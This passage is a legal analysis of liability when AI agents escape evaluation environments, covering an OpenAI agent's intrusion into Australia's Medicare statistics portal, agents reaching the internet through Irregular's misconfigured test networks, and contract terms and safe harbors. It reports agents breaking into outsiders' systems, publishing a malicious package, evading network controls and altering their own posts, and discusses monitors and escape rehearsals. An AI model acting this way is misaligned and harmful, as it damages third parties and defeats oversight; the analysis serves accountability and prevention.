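The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not seem to fit an agent that leaves a simulation, because nobody was trying it in the real world for its intended purpose.

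OpenAI's internal research model, which it never planned to release, therefore seems to fall outside the act. The act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the European market by July. Developers of the most powerful models on that market must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from a model's development, and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI could argue that its July test was not harmful enough to count as a serious incident.

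The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026, after the intrusions into Hugging Face and the AISI incident. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the money would not go to an affected organization. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

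The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover the models in the summer's incidents. An earlier start date would probably not have helped claimants, because a maker escapes liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which is normally true of a model being tested inside a lab.

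Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for physical or psychological injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent deleted a student's family photographs, the student could have a claim if the agent's model was on the market. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, but it could still sue under a country's ordinary law of negligence.

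### The agent in the Medicare portal

In Australia's case, an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. It was not taking part in a security evaluation, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) issued for a review of the incident describe a non-public model on "an internet research task". CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) places the incident during training. Both accounts can be true, since labs train agents on such tasks.

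Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19. Other accounts date the breach to June 18, which was still the date in California.

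Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures, and it is separate from patients' records. The agent took public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or passwords. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four government systems in all.

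OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. It did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after that record. It sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating first and accepted that it should have shared its early findings.

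The government also lost time. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, so its staff first saw the email on the afternoon of September 11. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

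Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. He said the government would seek "urgent advice on whether any offences have occurred" and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

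### Australian law and corporate culture

The closest Australian offense is unauthorized access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code (Part 10.7). The lawyer Blaine Hattie gave it as a relevant example in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant caused the access, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

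Under Part 10.7 of the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and the employee who launched the agent surely did that. This test avoids the dispute in Amazon's case against Perplexity over who accesses a computer when an agent acts. Whether the data was restricted is less clear. The Code protects data behind an access control system, but the agent entered through a public page. The statistics on that page were not restricted, though a prosecutor could argue that the server's internal files were.

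The main difficulty is proving the required mental state, as it is under the CFAA. OpenAI's staff wanted public information about health spending, and nothing published so far shows that anyone wanted or knew about a break-in. A more serious offense in Part 10.7 covers people who modify data and are reckless about impairing it, but they must also know that the modification is unauthorized. The agent's small test file did not impair the portal.

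Hattie considered AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind", because a prosecutor must prove that the person or company that deployed them had the intent or knowledge. Part 2.5 of the Code makes this easier against a company. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that expressly or tacitly "authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

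In Australian law, a company's culture includes its attitudes, policies and practices, either throughout the business or in the part where the offense occurred. United States federal law has no equivalent, because it requires an employee with a guilty mind. Suppose a research team regularly sees its agents break into outside websites, jokes about it and never fixes it. An Australian prosecutor could use that tolerance as evidence that the company permitted the break-ins, while an American prosecutor would have to find an employee who intended one of them.

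This theory is hard to apply to OpenAI because some of the company's worst decisions came after the Medicare breach, including letting the ExploitGym run continue after a security alert and restarting it in July. The best earlier evidence is from late May, when staff saw agents reach the internet against the rules and raised no general alarm. That suggests OpenAI tolerated agents that evaded controls inside its own network. The Medicare agent was allowed on the internet, so a prosecutor would need evidence that OpenAI also tolerated agents breaking into outsiders' systems.

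Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers build models to overcome obstacles. A prosecutor could use this point to argue about culture, saying that if OpenAI rewarded agents for finding data and didn't penalize them for breaking in to get it, the training was a company practice that led to the offense. The argument is inventive, and a court might answer that Parliament was thinking of how a company influences its staff.

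It is also unsettled whether a company's culture can establish fault when no individual was at fault. The Code attributes an employee's act to the company and treats the company's fault as a separate question, which suggests that it can. But the Code also refers to a company permitting an offense and to the employee who committed it, which suggests that a human must have committed the offense. Courts have had few chances to decide because prosecutors have rarely used the provision. If an offense requires intention, however, the Code does not allow fault to be established by proving only that the directors were reckless.

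Even if convicted, OpenAI would face a small fine, at most A$198,000 for one offense. The usual formula converts a two-year maximum prison term into 120 penalty units (24 months × 5), and a court can fine a company five times that, or 600 units. Each unit was worth A$330 in June 2026. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, he says, it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

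### The Australian government's response

On November 10 Albanese released 18 recommendations from the government's review and accepted all of them, but kept the review's report and findings private. The eighth is that officials consider a new offense of failure to prevent harm. It would apply if a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the wording). Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

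This would fill the gap in the Budapest Convention's supervision rule, because the harmful conduct could be the model's, without a human first committing a crime. Britain's offense of failing to prevent bribery, in force since 2011, still requires a person who pays the bribe. But the Australian wording covers the company that develops the model, so it might miss an evaluation partner that left the agent's network open.

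Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) sets out two recommendations on reporting. The government should consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behavior and incidents involving agents within a fixed time. It should also explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, like Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use reports of cyberattacks. Those limits mainly stop the government from using what a company volunteers as grounds for regulatory action against it. Similar protections for AI incidents would make it safer for a lab to search its old logs.

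Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the new standards would apply to every frontier model company that wants to operate in Australia and would carry financial penalties, which the government had not yet specified.

It is unclear whether the police ever had a case. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked if OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically committed a crime. No referral to the federal police had become public by early December.

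### When the test runs in another country

All these countries claim jurisdiction over attacks on computers in their territory, even if everyone responsible was abroad, and over attacks launched from their territory on computers abroad. If an evaluator in London starts an agent on a rented server in Virginia, and the agent breaks into a company's computers in Munich, prosecutors in Britain, the United States and Germany could all investigate.

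A case under the Computer Misuse Act needs a significant link with Britain. It is enough that either the defendant or the target computer was there. Since 2015 the Act has also covered what British citizens do abroad, if it is a crime in that country too. The EU directive requires member states to have jurisdiction when the offender acted on their territory, when the attacked system was there, and when one of their nationals acted abroad, at least if the act is a crime where it was committed.

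Part 10.7 of the Australian Code applies when conduct abroad has a result in Australia, so it covers the Medicare breach. If a foreigner's conduct took place wholly overseas, the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution in writing. But the Code treats sending an electronic communication into Australia as conduct partly in Australia, so a prosecutor could argue that prosecuting OpenAI wouldn't require consent.

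A country with jurisdiction may still struggle to get a defendant into court. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If American law would not punish an accidental intrusion, Australia could not easily extradite an engineer from San Francisco for it. Countries cannot extradite a company, and American courts do not normally collect another country's criminal fines. Regulators have more leverage because they can make compliance a condition of doing business, as the EU does and Australia plans to do.

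| | United States (CFAA) | Britain | EU directive, with Germany as the example | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information; separate damage offenses | Causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorized access; separate impairment offenses | Access without right by infringing a security measure; Germany requires specially protected data | Causing unauthorized access to restricted data; separate impairment offenses |
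| Mental state for access | Intent | Intent, and knowledge that the access is unauthorized | Intent; in Germany, accepting a recognized possibility can suffice | Intent, and knowledge that the access is unauthorized |
| How a company becomes liable | Through an employee who commits the crime on the job and partly for the company's benefit | Normally through a senior person with the guilty mind; the Crown is probably immune from prosecution | Through a leading person's crime, or poor supervision that allows someone else's; Germany imposes fines without a conviction | Through its directors or senior managers, or a culture that tolerated or led to the breach |
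| Protection for testers | The owner's permission; a charging policy that creates no rights | The owner's permission; a statutory defense is only a proposal | The owner's permission; the directive's preamble excludes acts without criminal intent | The owner's permission; no general defense for researchers |

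## Dividing responsibility among lab, evaluation partner and suppliers

When a lab and an outside company run a test together and the agent breaks into a stranger's system, the stranger can sue either company or both. According to ImmuniWeb's *Irregular won't reveal if more AI labs were hit*, it is unsettled whether the evaluation vendor, the lab or both owe the main legal obligation to the organizations in Irregular's tests. The companies can agree by contract how to share the cost, but none of the contracts behind the 2026 tests has become public.

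### Liability for a contractor's mistakes

If no contract term divides responsibility, a court would start with each company's own carelessness. Control of the test environment matters most, because a company can hardly be at fault for leaving open a connection it had no means of checking.

A claimant usually can't hold the lab liable for its partner's negligence. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court described the traditional rule that a client is not liable to third parties for an independent contractor's negligence, because the client has no right to control how the contractor works. If a roofer drops a hammer on a parked car, the car's owner has to sue the roofer, not the homeowner.

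Courts make an exception for dangerous work, under which a client can be liable if it should know that the work is likely to create a "peculiar risk of physical harm" to others unless someone takes special precautions. According to *Privette*, courts adopted this exception so that innocent victims would not have to depend on the contractor's solvency. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court of California applied a similar rule after an explosion in a tank that a contractor's crew was painting. Witnesses, including the client's own safety engineer, agreed that an adequate fan would have prevented the explosion. Checking for open internet connections is a similarly cheap precaution.

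A lab cannot avoid this exception by making its partner promise to be careful. The version in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the Iowa Supreme Court has quoted, applies even if the client "has provided for such precautions in the contract". Courts also recognize a related exception for inherently dangerous work, which a Texas appeals court treated as a separate rule in *Gaspard v. Cox*.

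A hacking test seems dangerous enough for either exception, but the peculiar-risk rule covers physical harm, and the agents mostly copied data. A claimant's best facts come from Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents, which reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company whose name matched its fictional target. For the peculiar-risk rule to apply, a court would still have to treat lost data as physical harm. It would have some reason to, since a victim whose records were deleted depends on the contractor's solvency as much as one whose warehouse burned down.

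The contractor rule doesn't protect a lab from liability for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* (2025), a paper on AI agents, describes two such claims. A client can be liable for negligent hiring if it fails to look into the practices of the firm it hires, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the firm's work. A lab that writes the prompt and can read the logs will also find it hard to argue that it had no control.

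Claimants should separate claims over a company's own conduct from claims over its contractor's negligence. In an Indiana asbestos case, a jury found a power company 13% at fault for the illness of a contractor's employee, without specifying whether it blamed the company's own conduct or the contractor's. The Indiana Supreme Court then held that the company was not liable for the contractor's negligence.

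If both companies are at fault, California lets the claimant collect all its economic losses from either one, a rule known as joint liability. The company that pays can then seek contribution, which is repayment of the other company's share. Many states limit joint liability, and in some of them each defendant normally pays only its own share, so the claimant bears the loss if one defendant cannot pay.

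### A lab testing alone

OpenAI built the environment for the ExploitGym test, wrote the instructions and ran the agents. If Hugging Face proved negligence, OpenAI could not blame a partner or a misunderstanding between companies. It could seek contribution only from the maker of the flawed software, or argue that Hugging Face or its users had been careless with passwords. This is the simplest arrangement for a claimant, although foreseeability may be harder to prove than in Anthropic's case.

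### Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular operated the environments in Anthropic's incidents and, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), also in an incident that Meta disclosed and another involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) described the same pattern as Anthropic. Its models were told that they had no internet access, a misconfiguration gave them access anyway, and one attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's.

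Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Irregular says that it normally checks whether an invented company name belongs to a real company, but that the check missed this domain, which was not widely known. It attributed the match to "human oversight". The instructions gave the models the target's name and the addresses of the practice machines, yet in a few runs the models targeted the real domain.

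Irregular also wrote that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete evaluations involving at least thousands of simulations. Irregular could argue that the labs share the blame for rushed work if they insisted on that schedule. But a specialist can refuse a deadline it can't meet safely, and testing whether a machine can reach the internet doesn't take days.

Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular had offered three explanations for the name clash. They imply that a check failed, that such checks have an unavoidable limit, and that the domain appeared after Irregular had designed the exercise. Only a failed check suggests carelessness rather than bad luck, so a claimant would want to know which explanation is true.

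The shared name explains only part of what happened, while the open connection was common to all the incidents. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reported a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The model that published a malicious software package and the one that scanned 9,000 targets were not misled by a shared name.

Three labs ran models in Irregular's environments and found that the models had reached the internet by mistake. That makes it less likely that Anthropic alone misunderstood the setup. It also suggests that none of the labs tested the connection before the runs, which Irregular could use to argue that its customers were careless too.

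Anthropic's share of the responsibility has grown as it has learned more. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by the same partner, Irregular, so open connections had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic first described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it now also attributes them to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Irregular did not train those models, so it could cite the new assessment to shift some of the fault to Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that, according to the same assessment, none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

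On these facts, a jury could reasonably assign the larger share of responsibility to Irregular, which built the network and sells secure testing. Evidence that Anthropic had approved internet access would change that. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the existing records may not show whether Anthropic approved it.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this is not a legal admission of sole fault. The sentence is about repairs, and "as if" marks a working assumption. Anthropic also linked it to a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice of looking for causes without assigning blame, and the same post mentions precautions that both companies could have taken. Even a direct admission would not settle liability, because a court decides for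 itself whether a company owed a duty and what share of the harm it caused.

A claimant could still try to show the sentence to a jury, since a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. Federal and California evidence rules bar a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Those rules give less protection to a public explanation of what went wrong. Anthropic's concession that checking the internet connections would have helped is therefore more useful to a claimant than its general acceptance of responsibility.

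### The AI Security Institute

AISI is a public body that ran its own test, opened the internet connection and switched off the labs' filters, so it was not Anthropic's or OpenAI's contractor in any ordinary sense. Anyone suing the labs would have to argue that they were careless to give AISI that much freedom. American courts recognize a similar claim, negligent entrustment, against someone who lends a car to a friend he knows is drunk.

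The labs have a good defense, because AISI was an experienced government tester. A claim against a lab would be stronger if the lab knew that AISI planned to leave internet access open without monitoring the runs live. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The announcement suggests that a lab can attach conditions to the use of its models, though it does not show what OpenAI knew in July.

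AISI's legal status could make claimants more likely to pursue the labs. People can sue the British government in Britain for its employees' carelessness, but foreign states have broad immunity in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the immunity exception for civil wrongs applies only when the entire wrong takes place in the United States. AISI could make the same argument about a test it ran from Britain. In a state with full joint liability, an American lab that was 10% at fault could then have to pay an affected organization's whole loss and try to recover what it paid beyond its share from the British government.

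### The maker of flawed software

OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory. Its maker, JFrog, could argue that it sells Artifactory as a tool for distributing software, and that OpenAI chose to use it as a barrier around hacking agents.

Even well-made software has unknown flaws, so finding one does not prove that the supplier was careless. A claimant would need evidence that JFrog had ignored reports, taken too long to fix a known problem or fallen below ordinary programming standards. Commercial licenses usually cap what a supplier owes its customer, which could limit OpenAI's claim against JFrog. OpenAI's license would not bind Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would still face the rule against recovering purely financial losses from a careless stranger. JFrog's share of the responsibility therefore looks small unless new facts emerge.

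A company that designs and hosts practice networks for labs is in a weaker legal position than JFrog, because keeping the agent inside those networks is part of the service it sells. Anat Lior told Axios that labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

### Terms for an evaluation contract

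Companies that hire people to break into their systems already use detailed agreements. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a template for "rules of engagement", which identify the systems to test, name the people to contact and set criteria for stopping. The *Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, written by security professionals, tells testers to confirm that the client owns the listed addresses before attacking them.

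A case in Iowa shows why the right person has to sign the authorization. In September 2019 the state's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings, and two Coalfire employees entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. They carried a letter of authorization, but the county owned the building, and the sheriff had them arrested. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

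The draft below adapts such agreements to a lab and an outside evaluator. The time limits are illustrative.

1. The agent may attack only the machines listed by network address in the attached schedule. The owner of every machine has signed the schedule.
2. The evaluator checks every route out of the test network in the 24 hours before each evaluation. A named engineer at the lab reviews the results before any agent starts.
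3. A monitor with a copy of the schedule watches every run and ends it if the agent contacts an unlisted machine. Either party may stop the whole evaluation. It resumes only when both have approved the repair in writing.
4. Each party keeps its complete logs for five years, in a place where the agent cannot change them. The lab also keeps the model's full reasoning and shares it with the evaluator after an incident.
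5. A party that suspects an agent has reached an outsider tells the other within 24 hours. The evaluator tells the outsider within 72 hours, and the lab does so if the evaluator fails to.
6. The parties pay an affected organization's reasonable costs of investigation, repair and notification within 60 days, whoever was at fault. The organization may enforce this promise itself.
7. A party that broke these terms repays the other for any resulting loss.
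8. Each party carries insurance that expressly covers harm an AI agent does to outsiders during a test.

The federal government has recommended several of these measures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organizations to give agents clear limits, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and verify containment before resuming after an incident. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the guidance as voluntary and as the government's most detailed on securing test environments. The parties could make it binding by including it in their contracts.

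The check before each evaluation could include a rehearsed escape attempt. Anthropic now asks partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and then report whether it succeeded. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise is solvable. Limits in the prompt should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements about the network that may be false.

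Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because ordinary tools flag most of what a hacking agent is supposed to do. It found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The schedule in the draft avoids much of this problem because the monitor only has to check whether the machine is on the list, not whether an action looks malicious. That check becomes much harder if the test needs broad internet access, which is a good reason to require separate approval for such access.

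Lowenstein Sandler notes that the developers gave AISI only summaries of the models' reasoning, which AISI warned might be less faithful than the full version. The firm also recommends keeping records that an agent can't edit, since AISI's agent had altered its own public posts. Keeping them for five years would match the usual time limit for federal charges.

A contract term requiring notice of incidents would have made a difference within AISI's test as well as for outsiders. AISI detected the activity on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment. A small business that has never dealt with a lab has no such agreement, so the contract between the lab and the evaluator has to include the duty to notify it.

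The promise to pay outsiders may be the most valuable part of the draft. It covers investigation costs, which negligence law may not, and spares a small company from proving who was at fault. American and English law allow an outsider to enforce some contracts made for its benefit, but the contract should state that right clearly. Government evaluators may need different terms, since American federal agencies generally cannot promise to cover unlimited future losses.

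### Who pays for a $400,000 loss

In an ordinary penetration test, the client chooses the targets and often agrees to indemnify the tester (cover its losses) if the client listed a system it didn't own. In an AI evaluation, the lab supplies the attacking agent and the partner often supplies the network, so either can cause an escape. Indemnities should therefore depend on which party failed to do its job. Many contracts use a simpler, capped indemnity, and its wording can matter more than the amount of the cap.

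Suppose an agent leaves a partner's network and causes a stranger $400,000 in recoverable losses. The jury assigns 60% of the fault ($240,000) to the partner for leaving a connection open and 40% ($160,000) to the lab for not checking. The stranger collects the full $400,000 from the lab, which has more money.

Without a contract, the lab recovers $240,000 from the partner. The result changes if the partner had promised to indemnify the lab for its losses from the test, up to $100,000. If the promise applies on top of contribution, the partner repays its own $240,000 share and another $100,000 of the lab's share, so the lab pays $60,000. If $100,000 is instead the most the partner can owe the lab for any reason, the lab pays $300,000.

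| Situation | Lab pays | Partner pays | Stranger bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No contract | $160,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity of up to $100,000, on top of contribution | $60,000 | $340,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 cap on everything the partner owes the lab | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Partner insolvent and uninsured, with or without the contract | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lab insolvent and uninsured, with or without the contract | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
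| Partner insolvent and uninsured, in a state without joint liability | $160,000 | $0 | $240,000 |

The overall cap also makes the result depend on which party the stranger collects from. If the partner paid the $400,000, it could demand the lab's $160,000 share but would owe the lab $100,000 under the indemnity, so the lab would pay only $60,000. The parties could avoid this dependence by agreeing on their final shares in advance.

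An indemnity covers only as much as the company giving it can pay. EDRM reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, so it could probably pay an award of this size. If a malicious package ran on thousands of companies' systems, the damages could exceed what a firm like that could pay, so the draft also requires insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares mandatory AI insurance to the insurance drivers must carry.

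An ordinary business insurance policy may not cover all the losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Many policies also limit payment "per occurrence", so the payout could depend on whether one open connection that led to several intrusions counts as one occurrence or several. Irregular's argument that the labs' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" could reduce the number of deductibles it pays, but could also leave all the victims sharing a single limit.

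### What the contract cannot do

A lab and an evaluator cannot agree between themselves to authorize an agent to enter a third party's system. Their agreement also does not bind prosecutors, regulators or the third party, who can refuse the promised payment and sue for more. California voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful when committing it, so a lab could not reliably indemnify an engineer who watches a break-in and lets it continue.

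### Advance agreements with platforms

A lab could ask in advance for permission from the platforms its agents are most likely to reach. Cloud companies already give human testers similar permission. Microsoft lets customers test their own systems on its Azure cloud without asking first, but forbids them to test other customers' systems.

An agreement with GitHub or Hugging Face could provide an emergency contact, require both sides to preserve logs, and waive claims for accidental breaches of the platform's terms. Lowenstein Sandler reports that GitHub suspended the account AISI's agent had created. Such an agreement could speed up that kind of response.

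Agreements with platforms would not have covered most of the outsiders in the 2026 incidents, because most were not platforms. An agreement with the operator of Python's package registry would not have covered the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package. Modal could not have consented on behalf of the customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over. No one would have thought to seek consent from the company that had the same name as Irregular's fictional target.

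Platforms also have reasons to refuse. Their security staff would have to work out whether an attack was a test, and real attackers could copy a label that identified test traffic.

### A statutory safe harbor

Legislatures can limit a third party's claims or rule out prosecution, which private agreements cannot do. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches to harm from AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for safety measures such as outside audits, and compensation without proof of fault. A safe harbor for evaluations could combine the last two. An evaluator that verified its containment, stopped the agent promptly, told the victims and paid their losses would be protected from prosecution and punitive damages.

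An Ohio law in force since 2018 is a partial model for protecting evaluators. It gives a company that follows a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense when people sue it for failing to prevent a data breach. The federal guidance on AI testing could serve as the standard for evaluators, although lawmakers would have to turn its general advice into conditions that a court can check. Only Congress could protect evaluators from both the CFAA and every state's law, and even then foreign prosecutors could still charge them.

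None of the tests described above would clearly have qualified for a safe harbor with serious conditions. Irregular's network had an open connection, AISI had chosen to allow internet access, and OpenAI had restarted its test within days of agents taking over a server. Such a safe harbor would have done little for the evaluators involved, but it would give future evaluators a reason to meet its conditions.

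That reason may be weak under current law. Accidental intrusions are probably not federal crimes, and negligence law may not cover the victims' main costs, so a lab would gain little by promising to pay everyone. Labs would have more reason to make that promise if Congress first made evaluators liable for intrusions by their agents and then offered relief to those that met the conditions.

Critics can object that any protection weakens the incentive to contain agents. A lab might take only the precautions the statute lists, even when its staff know of a better one. Suppose an unlisted precaution costs $5,000 and removes a 2% chance of $1 million in harm, as the network check does in the negligence example. If the statute caps compensation at $100,000, the precaution saves the lab only $2,000 on average, so the lab has a financial reason to skip it.

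This is a strong objection to capping compensation, but a weaker one to limiting criminal charges and punitive damages. A lab that still has to pay every victim in full keeps most of its financial reason to take care, and with those other penalties limited, it has less to fear from searching its old logs.
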